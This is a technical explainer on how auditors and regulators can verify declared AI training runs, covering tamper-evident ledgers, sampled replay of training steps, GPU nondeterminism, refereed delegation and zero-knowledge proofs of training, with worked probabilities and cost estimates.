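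The extended version adds a fourth part, H(ex_ante_claims), which commits the developer to promises about the run. These can include a maximum FLOP total, a maximum number of training steps, the type of training and a filter for the data. For the declared run, the developer might promise a max_total_flops of 4 × 10^25. The commitment prevents the developer from raising this limit afterwards, but it can't by itself stop the chips from exceeding it. Later proofs about individual steps can carry a running total that must stay below the limit. The design calculates the total from arch_spec, so the promise should also specify whether it counts repeated operations.

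During training, the software computes Merkle roots for six arrays of numbers in each layer at every step. It combines these and the updated weights into a commitment for the step, and then extends a chain:

anchor_t = H(anchor_(t−1) ∥ commitment for step t ∥ network tag ∥ t)

The full formula also includes a fixed label. The network tag comes from an outside device that monitors the data-centre cables. If the developer later alters training step 500, anchor 500 and every anchor after it change. When the run ends, the auditor signs a message containing the opening commitment, the number of steps and the final anchor, which prevents the developer from lengthening or shortening the run. The auditor then opens the seed.

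The signature fixes the hashes but doesn't ensure that anyone still has the data behind them. A provider that deletes old weights can't produce them if the seed selects them. One copy of a 405-billion-parameter model's weights takes about 810 gigabytes. Keeping the weights from 100 training steps would take 81 terabytes, which is modest for a cluster of this size, but keeping them from all 100,000 steps of a run would take 81 petabytes.

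Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues offer two solutions. The developer can keep occasional checkpoints and recompute the missing steps exactly, or the auditor can divide the run into windows, each with its own seed. With windows, the developer has to answer the auditor's questions before deleting that window's data. If the declared run has 100,000 steps in 68 days, a step takes about 59 seconds and a window of 100 steps closes every 98 minutes. A developer that can't open a selected step fails, with no second draw, because developers could otherwise benefit from losing inconvenient data.

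### How much data goes on the ledger

Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, so six roots per layer make 756 roots for each training step. At 32 bytes per hash, the totals for a run of 100,000 steps are:

| What the developer posts | Number of hashes | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Every layer's roots at every step | 75.6 million | 2.4 gigabytes |
| One anchor per step | 100,000 | 3.2 megabytes |
| One anchor per window of 100 steps | 1,000 | 32 kilobytes |

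Signatures and other overhead might add a few hundred bytes to each posting, but the last option would still take up less than one megabyte for the whole run. Storage on the ledger is therefore not a problem if the developer posts only periodic roots. The 2.4 gigabytes of detailed roots must still be stored somewhere, and the auditor would be wise to keep a copy. Computing them costs more than storing them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that it would add 0.5 to 1.5 per cent to the cost of training, though they have not yet measured this at full scale.

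Su and colleagues post even less. Their provider puts two roots on the ledger after training has finished, one for the final model and one for the states saved along the way. These are enough for an auditor who will re-run parts of the training, but they don't show that the record existed during training, and the provider could have assembled it just before posting. A provider that posts every 98 minutes can rewrite at most the last 98 minutes of its record.

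### What a closed record establishes

An auditor with a closed record knows the order of its entries and that nobody has edited them since they were posted. If the roots are on a shared ledger, the auditor also knows that the provider has not shown another regulator a different version.

Committing entries to a ledger doesn't make them true, as with the false declaration in the earlier example. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that without an independent witness, a trainer could fabricate consistent commitments for computations that never happened. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which proposes a similar ledger linking training documents to the model's weights, concedes that its checks show the record's integrity but don't verify that the training was done correctly. The record becomes useful evidence when someone opens parts of it and re-runs them, or compares them with measurements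 the provider doesn't control.

Sampling can't establish completeness either, because the seed selects only from what the provider committed. Committing one record per chip per day can help a little, because the auditor can count 1,474,560 entries and notice if any listed chip is missing for a day. This check can't detect a chip that the provider never listed.

### Whether this needs a blockchain

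Almost everything in the procedure works with any record that has reliable dates and that nobody can edit undetected. A transparency log is one of at least four ways to keep such a record. It is an append-only Merkle tree that one operator runs and outsiders monitor. Web browsers rely on these logs to expose wrongly issued website certificates.

| Option | Who has to be honest | Cost | What rivals can see |
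|---|---|---|---|
| Public blockchain | Most of the network, by stake or computing power | A fee for each posting | Every posting, its time and the account behind it |
| Permissioned ledger | Enough of the member organisations | Each member runs a node | Little, unless they are members |
| Transparency log | The operator, or monitors who compare its signed roots | One operator and several monitors | Whatever the operator publishes |
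| Regulator's signed database | The regulator | One database | Nothing, unless it leaks |

If the regulator keeps the commitments in a database and returns a signed receipt for each one, the provider can prove what it filed and when, and the regulator can't alter an entry without contradicting the receipt it signed. Shavit's proposal is similar. Each chip sends a signed hash to a central server and waits for an acknowledgement before it resumes work. Receipts don't prevent collusion, because a regulator and a provider that agree to replace a record can both discard the old receipt, and nobody else has a copy.

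Karamuk and colleagues deal with collusion without using a blockchain. The provider sends its commitment to several independent servers and needs a signed receipt from each, so a single honest server is enough to prevent backdating. However, the audit can fail if one required server is down. Their experiments ran on local machines and did not test delays over long distances. The default deadline of a few seconds would be stricter than a quarterly filing needs, but the protocol can wait for a later beacon value.

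A blockchain has one small advantage over the log and the database, which is that the contract holding the provider's bond can act on a missed deadline automatically. Akther, Arobee and colleagues (2025), in *Blockchain as a Platform for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transparency*, suggest that a permissioned ledger may suit regulated settings better than Ethereum, but they leave the comparison to future work and do not consider whether a log would be enough.

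Within one country, a regulator's database with signed receipts seems sufficient, especially if the regulator also posts the database's root to a public log daily. Rival states have a stronger case for a shared ledger because they may not accept any single operator. They could use either a permissioned ledger with nodes on both sides or a set of receipt servers, with each side controlling at least one.

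A public chain can also leak commercial secrets, even when every posting is only a hash. A rival that sees an opening commitment on 12 January and a closing one on 21 March knows when to expect a new model. A gap in the postings suggests a breakdown. If the developer posts after every 100 training steps, the intervals reveal how long a step takes, which helps a rival estimate the model's size. If it posts six roots for each layer, a rival that counts 756 roots can work out that the model has 126 layers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues reply that regulated developers already disclose the number of layers and the approximate scale, but they disclose these to a regulator, whereas a public chain would reveal them to competitors.

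A provider can hide most of this by posting one root for all its jobs at the same hour every day, whether or not a run is under way. But it can then rewrite up to a day of its record instead of 98 minutes, and the developer has to store about 15 windows of weights, or 1.2 petabytes, until each day's seed appears.

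## Re-running samples of a declared training run

An auditor can test a closed training record by repeating part of the calculation. The inputs to each training step are the current weights, the next batch of examples, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far an update moves the weights. The auditor can run a step again with the same inputs and compare the new weights with those in the record.

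Repeating a sample of training steps takes far less compute than repeating the whole run. If the declared run took 68 days to complete 100,000 steps on 16,384 H100s, the same chips could repeat 300 of those steps in about five hours.

### From a chip's memory to a training transcript

Shavit builds an inspection scheme on this idea and on the randomly timed weight hashes described earlier. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each chip holds a portion of the weights, called a shard. Whenever the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) logs a hash, it also saves a snapshot of the shard. A shard contains millions or billions of numbers, so a different training run is extremely unlikely to produce the same one.

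Inspectors later pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for tampering and read the hashes. For each hash, the developer has to supply a training transcript, which consists of the settings, the training data in the order the run used it, and weights saved at intervals. The auditor chooses some pairs of saved weights that are k steps apart, W_i and W_(i+k). Starting from W_i, the auditor trains on the recorded batches, obtains W′_(i+k), and accepts the segment if

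‖W_(i+k) − W′_(i+k)‖ < ε

The bars stand for the distance between the two lists of numbers, and ε is a tolerance for small hardware differences. If the transcript passes, the auditor can use it to calculate how much compute the run used or to check what data went into it.

Restarting a run requires more than the saved weights. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a system for auditing outsourced fine-tuning, also saves the optimiser's running averages, the state of the random number generator, the learning-rate schedule and the position in the data. Adam, the usual optimiser, keeps two extra numbers for every weight, so a checkpoint for a model with 405 billion weights is about 4.9 terabytes at 32-bit precision, six times the 810 gigabytes given earlier for the weights alone.

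### Proof-of-learning and forged transcripts

Shavit's method of re-running segments comes from *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), which used it for a different purpose, to prove ownership of a model. Someone who trained a model has its intermediate weights and the order of its data, which a thief who copied only the finished weights lacks. The owner's proof records the model's states during training, the data used to reach each state, signatures of that data, and details such as the training settings. The design aimed to make checking a proof take less computation than producing one, and to add little computation to training.

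Verifiers re-ran the segments in which the weights changed most, because they assumed that honest training mostly changes the weights in small steps. Researchers later found ways to forge proofs that passed the original check. Shavit describes the whole approach as heuristic, meaning it relies on tests that seem to work rather than on a proof of security.

A cloud provider is also a more dangerous forger than a thief, because it knows the true run, which gives it much more material to work from, and it may be willing to spend more than the original training cost on a false transcript. Shavit therefore looks for a method in which verification takes at most J time and no forger can produce a passing false transcript in less than F time, with J small and F very large. Finding a method that provably does this is left as an open problem.

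*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes two ways to make forgery harder. The developer commits in advance to the random seed that training will use. The verifier also checks whether saved weights do better on recently seen examples than on others, as they should, because a model temporarily fits examples it has just seen unusually well. In experiments, these checks caught a wide variety of attacks, including every one then known from the proof-of-learning literature. The results are weaker evidence that the checks would catch new attacks. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verde* that both methods lack rigorous guarantees and may suit only low-value tasks.

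*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) separates two properties that a declared run needs. It must be faithful, meaning that running the declared work produces the declared results, and unique, meaning that nobody could practically produce a faithful declaration without doing that work. Re-running segments tests only whether a declaration is faithful. Rules about how training begins help with uniqueness. Without them, a provider might report one long run as several short ones, each "initialised" with the previous run's final weights. Shavit would require every run to generate its initial weights from a known random number generator and a short seed, which the auditor can check.

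Forgery is also harder if the provider has to commit to the training data in advance, because at that point it can't know which weights a chip will log. This works poorly for reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its own training data during training.

### How many steps to check

Suppose a fraction f of the recorded steps is false. A randomly chosen step is honest with probability 1 − f, so k independent checks all miss the false steps with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

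1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1 per cent of the steps are false and the auditor checks 300 at random, the chance of checking at least one false step is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. This chance is about the same whether the run has 100,000 steps or a million.

For short runs, an auditor who never picks the same step twice does slightly better. With N steps, of which b are bad, and k different steps checked, the exact probability is

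1 − C(N − b, k) / C(N, k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k steps from N. Xia and colleagues work this out for 10 checks in a run of 200 steps. The auditor catches 10 bad steps with a probability of 40.85 per cent, against 40.13 per cent by the simpler formula, but catches a single bad step only 5 per cent of the time.

A false step changes all the weights that follow it, but the later steps can still be computed correctly from those weights. If the provider tampers with step 500 and computes step 501 correctly from the result, an auditor who repeats only step 501 will find nothing wrong.

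Reaching a selected step can take more computation than repeating it. If the developer saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, the auditor has to replay about 50 steps on average to reach each selected step. For 300 selected steps, that could mean about 15,000 steps, or about ten days on the full cluster, although the total is lower when selected steps share a checkpoint. In *SciCheck* (2026), the developer saves every segment with its own starting point, so the verifier doesn't have to replay earlier steps. To limit storage, the developer posts a root to a ledger after each epoch (one pass through the data) and keeps only the segments that the seed then selects. *Training Witnesses* (2026) also issues challenges during the run, and records each update as a compact numerical sketch of the weights before and after it.

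An auditor could instead focus on steps that look suspicious. In ReplayAudit, the provider reports the model's error and the size of each update, and the auditor checks unusual steps more often. In tests on a model with 7 billion weights, the unusual group contained 9 of 15 steps with an altered learning rate but only 1 of 15 steps where the provider had skipped an update. On a smaller model, targeting unusual steps cut audit time by 49 and 67 per cent for two kinds of learning-rate change, but raised it by 38 per cent for skipped updates. Xia and colleagues set the number of checks using knowledge of where the faults were, which a real auditor wouldn't have. Uniform sampling seems the better default for an untrusted provider, since its guarantee doesn't depend on anything the provider reports.

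### Rare changes and undeclared runs

Sampling is unlikely to catch rare deviations. If 10 steps in 100,000 are false, an auditor who checks 300 steps has only about a 3 per cent chance of finding any of them. If only one step is false, the auditor would have to check 95,000 steps to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

A regulator enforcing a FLOP limit can ignore ten steps, which are 0.01 per cent of the run's compute, but they matter to a regulator worried about hidden behaviour in the model. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) notes that a few data points can be enough to insert a backdoor, meaning behaviour that appears only on a secret cue. It concludes that probabilistic checks may miss such backdoors.

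Replay also doesn't show how long a step took, so the provider could declare a low utilisation to make room for the secret job and every replayed step would still match.

The secret job has no transcript to sample, but an inspector can look for it in Shavit's chip snapshots, using the same formula with chips in place of steps. Suppose the rule covers undeclared runs above 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the size of the secret job. Any snapshot from the job's second half is then incriminating. At a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, that half needs at least 965 chips working for 30 days. If each chip logs a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95 per cent of those chips will hold at least one from that period. Chips with such a snapshot make up 5.6 per cent of the provider's 16,384 chips, so inspecting 40 chips a month gives a 90 per cent chance of finding one, since 1 − (1 − 0.056)^40 is about 0.90.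 This assumes that the inspector has a complete list of the chips and that the logging firmware works on all of them.

### Same code, different bits

The tolerance ε is needed because two chips can correctly run the same code on the same data and get different results. Computers round after nearly every addition, so the order of additions can change a sum. In standard 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 gives 100,000,000, because the format has no room for the last digit. Subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0. If the chip subtracts first and then adds 1, it gets 1.

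A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of parallel lanes and combines the parts in an order that depends on its design. Donaghy and colleagues list other reasons that results differ between chips. Some chips round once when they multiply and add, and others round twice. Some treat numbers very close to zero as exactly zero, and different chips generate different random numbers from the same seed.

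Deterministic software gives the same result every time on one machine, but it can give a different result on another type of chip. *EigenAI* (2026) tested this on trained models answering prompts. Outputs from two separate H100 machines matched bit for bit in every test, while outputs from an A100 and an H100 never matched. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) also found that Nvidia chips run trained models deterministically unless the software uses atomic functions, which let parallel threads update the same value in whatever order they arrive.

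Small differences between runs grow during training. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) trained an image classifier, ResNet-50, and fine-tuned a small language model, GPT-2, on three types of Nvidia GPU. Repeated runs on the same type gave identical results, but the weights from runs on different types grew steadily further apart.

The easiest solution is to let the two results differ by up to a tolerance ε, but ε is hard to set well. If it is too small, honest providers fail, and if it is too large, a dishonest provider can hide changes. The noise also builds up, so longer segments need a larger ε. *SciCheck* adjusts for this in part by dividing the difference between the two results by the distance the weights moved during the segment.

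With a tolerance, the auditor also has to compare the full weights from both sides, because hashes only show whether two results are identical. If the results had to match exactly, the auditor could compare two 32-byte hashes, which even a smart contract can do.

### What exact results cost

If the auditor uses the same chips and software as the provider, deterministic training may be enough. *DASH* (2026), which studies the attention calculation in language models, reports that deterministic mode can lower throughput by up to 37.9 per cent. The loss for a whole run may be much smaller, because attention is only part of the work, but a 37.9 per cent loss across the entire declared run would extend it from 68 days to about 110, well past the end of the quarter. *DASH* also speeds up the slow part by as much as 1.28 times.

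Some developers already accept the overhead of deterministic training. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its DeepSeek-V4 model with software that is deterministic from end to end. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes similar work on reinforcement learning, which builds on software for running models. That earlier software had an overhead of about 34 per cent.

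Matching results across different chips adds more overhead. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* describes a method that calculates in higher precision and records how borderline numbers were rounded, so that the auditor can round them the same way. This removed all differences between the three GPU types. Arun and colleagues put its overhead at 20 to 40 per cent, plus 18 megabytes of rounding records per step for a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights. Their own software library, RepOps, fixes the order of additions on every chip. It increased training time for a model with about 1 billion weights by 67 per cent on an A100, and by 374 per cent on a smaller, older chip.

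Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn used RepOps to train OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights. They trained it on 400 billion tokens in 29.5 days with 48 H100s, and published the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anyone can replay a step on one ordinary machine, such as an Apple laptop, and should get exactly the published result. To make this possible, the software also had to fix the order of the training data and the order in which the 48 chips combined their results.

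Training this way took about five times as long as with standard optimised software. At that rate, the declared run would take 340 days. A regulator that can obtain H100s has little reason to ask for this, since determinism on one type of chip would be enough. The extra time makes more sense when the public is the auditor, or when rival states can't agree on which chips to use.

### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

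Verde instead requires very little computing power from the checker. The client gives the same job to two or more companies. If their final hashes match, the client accepts the result. If not, a referee finds the first operation where their calculations differ and repeats only that operation. Computer scientists call this refereed delegation.

The classic way to find the point is bisection, in which the referee compares the halfway states, discards the half that can't contain the first difference, and repeats. For 100,000 steps this takes at most 17 rounds. Arun and colleagues reduce the number of rounds by having each company send many hashes at once. With 100 checkpoints, the referee narrows the dispute to 1,000 steps. Both companies then re-run those steps and save another 100 checkpoints, which narrows the dispute to 10 steps, and one more round identifies the step where the runs first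 differ. Each company repeats only about 1 per cent of the run.

The referee then examines the individual operations in the training step, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Each company sends hashes of every operation's inputs and outputs, and the referee finds the first operation whose records differ. If the companies disagree about which operation belongs there, the referee checks the agreed model description. If they disagree about an input, the referee traces it back to the checkpoint or to an earlier operation. The referee has to calculate something only if they agree on the inputs but disagree on the output, and this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

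An honest company always wins such a dispute, so the client needs only one honest company among those it hires. If all of them return the same false answer, no dispute arises. In the design by Su and colleagues, a committee instead replays the sampled intervals and decides by majority vote, so the design fails if most members collude.

A smart contract could in principle act as the referee, but Arun and colleagues had not built one. Ethereum's software has no native support for numbers with decimal fractions, which makes even a single matrix multiplication awkward. The companies' results must also match exactly, or two honest companies could end up disputing a rounding difference.

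### Nodes that confirm each other's training

*Proof of Training* (Krzywiecki and Wechta, 2025) proposes a blockchain whose nodes are paid to repeat one another's training. A client publishes the model design, the dataset and a random seed, and pays a fee in advance. The protocol divides training into stages. Nodes download a stage, train the model on the next batch, and publish a hash of the resulting weights.

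A lazy node could copy another node's hash. To discourage this, each node must also show that it knows a "training secret", calculated from the model's errors on the individual examples, l_1 to l_b:

ρ = H(l_b ∥ H(l_(b−1) ∥ … H(l_1)…))

Each node first publishes a hash of ρ combined with a random value, which other nodes can check only if they have calculated ρ themselves. The client chooses how many nodes must confirm the stage before one of them reveals ρ in a new block. Nodes must also stake coins, which makes it expensive for one operator to pose as many nodes.

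The secret does not prove that a node completed a training step, because the node can calculate the errors from the forward pass, which is about a third of the work. The scheme also assumes that every node gets identical results, so honest nodes with different GPUs, such as A100s and H100s, could reject each other's work. Krzywiecki and Wechta link to a proof-of-concept program but report no model sizes or running times.

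The other experiments are small next to the running example, which has 405 billion weights:

| Work | Largest models tested | Kind of training |
|---|---|---|
| *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* | ResNet-50 and GPT-2 | Full training and fine-tuning |
| Arun and colleagues | 1 billion weights; 8 billion weights | Full training; fine-tuning, both on one GPU |
| Donaghy and colleagues | 1.61 billion weights | Full pre-training on 48 H100s |
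| Xia and colleagues | 7 billion weights audited; 14 billion replayed exactly | Fine-tuning a small set of added weights |

By the 6 × N × D shortcut, OPEN-1B took about 3.9 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly a ten-thousandth of the declared run.

### Why a frontier developer would object

To repeat a training step, the auditor needs the weights, the data and the code. Sampling fewer steps barely reduces how much is revealed to the auditor, because one checkpoint from late in the run is nearly the finished model. In ReplayAudit, the auditor sees all three, which may be acceptable when the auditor is the customer who ordered the training. *Proof of Training* requires the dataset and model design to be public, and considers computing on encrypted data too slow to be practical.

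Hiring a second company to repeat the entire run would be worse, because it would take another 27 million chip-hours and give that company a complete copy of the model. This would defeat the purpose of a treaty meant to limit who can build such models.

Shavit proposes a trusted cluster, a set of chips that both sides have checked and that has no outside connection. The developer brings the transcript into the cluster, the auditor's software checks it against the committed hashes and re-runs the selected segments, and only the verdict leaves. For the declared run, the cluster would need at least 61 H100s just to hold one checkpoint in memory. If it had 512 H100s and ran as efficiently as the original cluster, repeating 300 steps would take about six and a half days.

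A national regulator could probably build such a facility. Rival governments would find it much harder, because each would have to trust chips that the other might have tampered with, and exact comparison requires the same type of chip as the original run. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". A developer that won't bring its weights into any shared facility would need another way to show that a training step was correct, such as a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing else about the model.

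## Proving training steps without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof lets an auditor check that a calculation is correct without seeing the numbers in it. For a training step, those numbers are the weights, the training text and all intermediate results.

### Checking a multiplication the auditor can't see

Most of the arithmetic in a training step is matrix multiplication. A layer of the model multiplies a table of inputs, A, by a table of weights, B, to get a table of outputs, C. Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the provider claims that C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

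An auditor who could see all three tables would not need to repeat the multiplication. Freivalds' algorithm is cheaper. The auditor picks a random list of numbers r, such as (1, 10), and tests whether

A(Br) = Cr

Here Br is (65, 87), and both sides equal (239, 543). If the provider had claimed 51 instead of 50, the right-hand side would be (239, 553) and the test would fail. A wrong table is very unlikely to pass by luck if r comes from a large enough range. For tables with n rows and n columns, the multiplication takes about n^3 operations and the test about n^2.

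A provider that wants to keep the tables secret can publish commitments to them and prove that the hidden numbers satisfy the multiplication. Many systems do this with the sumcheck protocol. In a large model, each entry of C may be the sum of 16,384 products. Sumcheck reduces a claim about that sum to a claim about a single point in 14 rounds, because 2^14 is 16,384. In each round, the auditor sends a random number and the provider replies with a short formula that must be consistent with the previous one. The provider then opens its commitments at the point determined by the random numbers. Extra random values mask the replies so that they don't leak the weights.

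The commitments, the rule C = AB and the proof are public. The auditor learns nothing about the committed tables except that they obey the rule.

### Why cheap checking suits a ledger

A smart contract can't act as the auditor in this conversation, because it has no private source of random numbers. The provider can replace the auditor's random numbers with hashes of the messages so far, which turns the conversation into one file. Every node on a ledger can check the file against the posted commitments and get the same result, so the contract needs no oracle for this step.

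Checking is also fast. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a combined proof for 10,000 fine-tuning steps takes 132 milliseconds to check on a laptop. Producing the 10,000 separate proofs behind it, at 16.8 seconds each, would take about 47 hours. Allen and colleagues note that blockchains already use compact proofs to show that someone processed a batch of transactions correctly. File size may be a bigger problem than checking time, since the combined proof is 2.6 megabytes and every node would have to receive it.

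### What researchers have proved so far

The first proof systems for language models proved inference, which needs only the forward pass. ZKML did this for a small version of GPT-2, and zkLLM for models with up to 13 billion weights. Training is harder to prove because the proof must also cover the backward pass and the weight update. *zkDL* (2023) described itself as the first zero-knowledge proof of deep-learning training, and a later system, Kaizen, proved full training steps for an image classifier. VeriLoRA proves fine-tuning steps on language models, but only for a small set of added weights while the rest of the model stays fixed. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) found relatively few publications on proofs of training.

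*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids proving the backward pass. The developer commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses some test text, and the developer proves what score the model gets on it. The computation needed for the proof doesn't depend on how long training lasted. This could support a claim about a model's abilities, but it is little help with a compute declaration, because the score doesn't show how much computation produced the weights.

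| System | What it proves | Number of weights | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML | One output | 81 million | About 1 hour |
| zkLLM | One forward pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | 803 seconds |
| Kaizen | One full training step | 10 million | 882 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step on added weights | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | A finished model's score on 512 tokens | 1.1 to 13 billion | 41 to 131 seconds |

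The zkLLMPoT times are sums of separate benchmarks for the main operations, run on synthetic numbers. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, collect many such results and warn that differences in hardware, security level and input length make them hard to compare. They also list a blog post in which a company claims to prove the output of a 31-billion-weight model at 53 tokens per second on one H100. That would be about 20 times as fast per token as zkLLM, on a model more than twice the size, but nobody has peer-reviewed the claim.

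None of these systems has proved a full training step for a language model with billions of weights, and the model in the running example has 405 billion.

### Rounding and overhead

Proof systems use exact arithmetic on whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, as hours do on a clock, so the order of additions doesn't affect the result. GPUs round intermediate results, so A(Br) and Cr can differ slightly even when C is exactly what the chip should have produced, and Freivalds' test then rejects an honest provider.

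Most systems get around this by converting the model to whole numbers before proving anything, so the proof covers a slightly different calculation from the one the GPU performed. This may be good enough for checking a chatbot's answer, but it works badly for a training record because the converted calculation would produce different weights from the ones the provider committed to.

The other obstacle is the time and memory that proofs require. According to Xia and colleagues, a VeriLoRA proof takes about 1,000 times as long as the fine-tuning step it proves. AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, but proofs use numbers of 31 to 256 bits, and the provider has to commit to every intermediate value. Proving one fine-tuning step for a model with 7 billion weights allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, which fits on one chip only because the software handles one layer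 at a time. With a 1,000-fold overhead, proving every step of the declared run would occupy the same 16,384 chips for about 186 years.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates a much higher overhead, about 500,000 times. It divides ordinary inference speed, 668 tokens per second, by zkLLM's speed, which it takes to be one token per 803 seconds. But the 803 seconds cover a pass over 2,048 tokens. An A100 at half its peak speed would finish that pass in about a third of a second, so the overhead is probably closer to 2,400 times. The estimate is also for inference, although later work has quoted it as a figure for training. Either overhead is far too high for proving a whole training run.

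### The 2026 proposal

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that the provider prove only the parts of a training run that the auditor selects. An earlier framework, VeriML, also used sampling, proving randomly chosen iterations of simpler learning algorithms. The newer design applies sampling to the pre-training of very large models and is meant to prove the rounded arithmetic that the GPU actually performed.

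The method relies on a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that runs a program, in this case a public checker, and produces a proof that it ran correctly. When the auditor selects a training step, the provider loads the stored weights, repeats the step on ordinary GPUs, and feeds the intermediate numbers to the checker as private inputs. The checker compares a sample of them with the Merkle roots that the provider committed during training. The auditor doesn't see the weights, the data or the model's design.

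The provider produces the first proof, called the genesis proof, before the main run begins. After the provider publishes its opening commitment, the auditor picks random positions in the committed dataset. The provider runs one full training step on the examples at those positions, starting from the committed initial weights. It then proves that the examples came from those positions and that the step followed the committed description. Without this proof, the opening commitment would only be a signed statement of intent. The genesis proof shows that the provider can carry out the declared procedure once, but not that it used the procedure for the next 68 days.

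Step proofs cover the rest of the run. To check one entry in a layer's output, the checker:

1. opens the relevant row of inputs under the committed input root;
2. opens the matching column of weights under the weight root;
3. multiplies and adds the pairs in the declared order, rounding as the GPU does;
4. opens the claimed output and confirms that it is the same number.

To reproduce the rounding, the proof system splits each number into its sign, exponent and digits. These are all whole numbers, so it can express the GPU's rounding rule as exact equations. Each product takes about 90 equations to compute and add, so an entry with 16,384 products takes about 1.5 million. Different chips add in different orders, so for now each type of chip needs its own hand-written set of rules.

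### Where the figure of 4,605 comes from

An output table with 2,048 rows and 16,384 columns has about 33.6 million entries. Checking them all would take about 5 × 10^13 equations, so the auditor chooses a random sample of entries to check after the provider has committed to the table.

The sampling formula used earlier for training steps applies to entries too. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want the chance of missing every wrong entry to be at most 10^−20 when the fraction of wrong entries, f, is 1 per cent. For small f, the number of checks needed, k, is roughly

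k ≈ ln(10^20) / f = 46.05 / 0.01 = 4,605

The exact formula gives 4,583 checks, slightly fewer than 4,605. Detecting errors in 0.1 per cent of entries with the same certainty would take about ten times as many checks. If only ten of the 33.6 million entries are wrong, 4,605 checks have about a 0.14 per cent chance of finding one.

The figure of 10^−20 also applies only to a table the auditor has already selected, and the auditor may not select a false step. If 1 per cent of steps are false and the auditor selects 1,000, the chance of missing them all is 0.99^1000, or about 4 in 100,000. This risk is small but far larger than 10^−20, so it sets the limit on what the audit can detect.

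### A FLOP total with a ceiling

Each step proof includes the running FLOP total described earlier:

F(t) = F(t − 1) + FLOP in step t, with F(t) ≤ max_total_flops

If the declared run has 100,000 steps, each adds 3.8 × 10^20 FLOP. With the maximum of 4 × 10^25 FLOP from the earlier example, the last step the provider could prove is 105,263. The addition and comparison take almost no compute.

Because the total depends on the committed description, a provider might describe a smaller run than the real one. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that this is easier to catch than cheating in general. If the real model is wider than the declared one, its weights won't fit the committed Merkle tree. If the provider trains on twice the committed data, half of its batches will use examples that are missing from the dataset root, and seven random checks will have a 1 − 2^−7 chance, or about 99 per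 cent, of finding such a batch. Catching 10 per cent of extra data with the same probability takes 49 checks. A separate device that monitors the network would detect extra steps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that such an audit would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

### Estimated costs

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the cost of proofs for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B:

| What the auditor selects | Time on 1,024 GPUs | Cost |
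|---|---|---|
| One operation | 20 seconds | $12 |
| One layer, forward or backward | 1.8 minutes | $60 |
| Six consecutive layers | 11 minutes | $360 |
| A full step | 7 hours | $14,000 |

The suggested mix is 10,000 single operations, 500 layers, 100 groups of six layers and 10 full steps. This would cost about $326,000, or 0.33 per cent of a $100 million training budget. Fully proving 1,000 steps, the number in the calculation above, would cost about $14 million.

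The percentage is low because the proofs cover very little of the run. The estimate for a full step assumes tables covering only 2,048 tokens. One H100 at 40 per cent utilisation can train on that many tokens in about 13 seconds, while the proof takes more than 7,000 GPU-hours, about two million times as long. The declared run would also use about 156 million tokens in each of its 100,000 steps. Each entry in a weight update sums contributions from all of those tokens, so checking one entry exactly would take about 156 million multiplications instead of 2,048. Seven hours therefore looks much too low for a full step of this run, unless the auditor also samples within the batch.

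Most of the provider's extra cost comes from the training itself, which has to be deterministic and include the hashing. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate an overhead of 2 to 10 per cent, or $2 million to $10 million on the same budget. They measured only the main part of this, the slowdown from determinism, which was 1.6 to 8.2 per cent for a 7-billion-weight model on eight H100s. Their estimate excludes the extra cost of splitting each layer across several chips, as large runs usually do. In their tests, the existing deterministic settings for such splitting cut communication speed between chips by 64 to 89 per cent, and they propose writing new software to avoid this loss.

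The final proof size of about 200 kilobytes is also an estimate, as is the schedule of about 36 months to a deployable proof of concept, which would mean mid-2029. They expect custom verification chips to take six to ten years.

### What still has to work

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems in their proposal, and the riskiest is proving the backward pass. No one has done this for a complete language model using the GPU's own rounded arithmetic. The researchers suggest starting with a model with a million weights, about 400,000 times smaller than the one in the running example. They say that a fundamental obstacle here would force them to redesign the protocol.

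The basic design also covers only dense models, which use all their weights on every token. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 are instead mixtures of experts, in which a small network sends each token to a few specialised parts of the model. A proof for such models would have to show that each token went to the correct parts, and the provider would have to commit to every assignment and to a rule for breaking ties.

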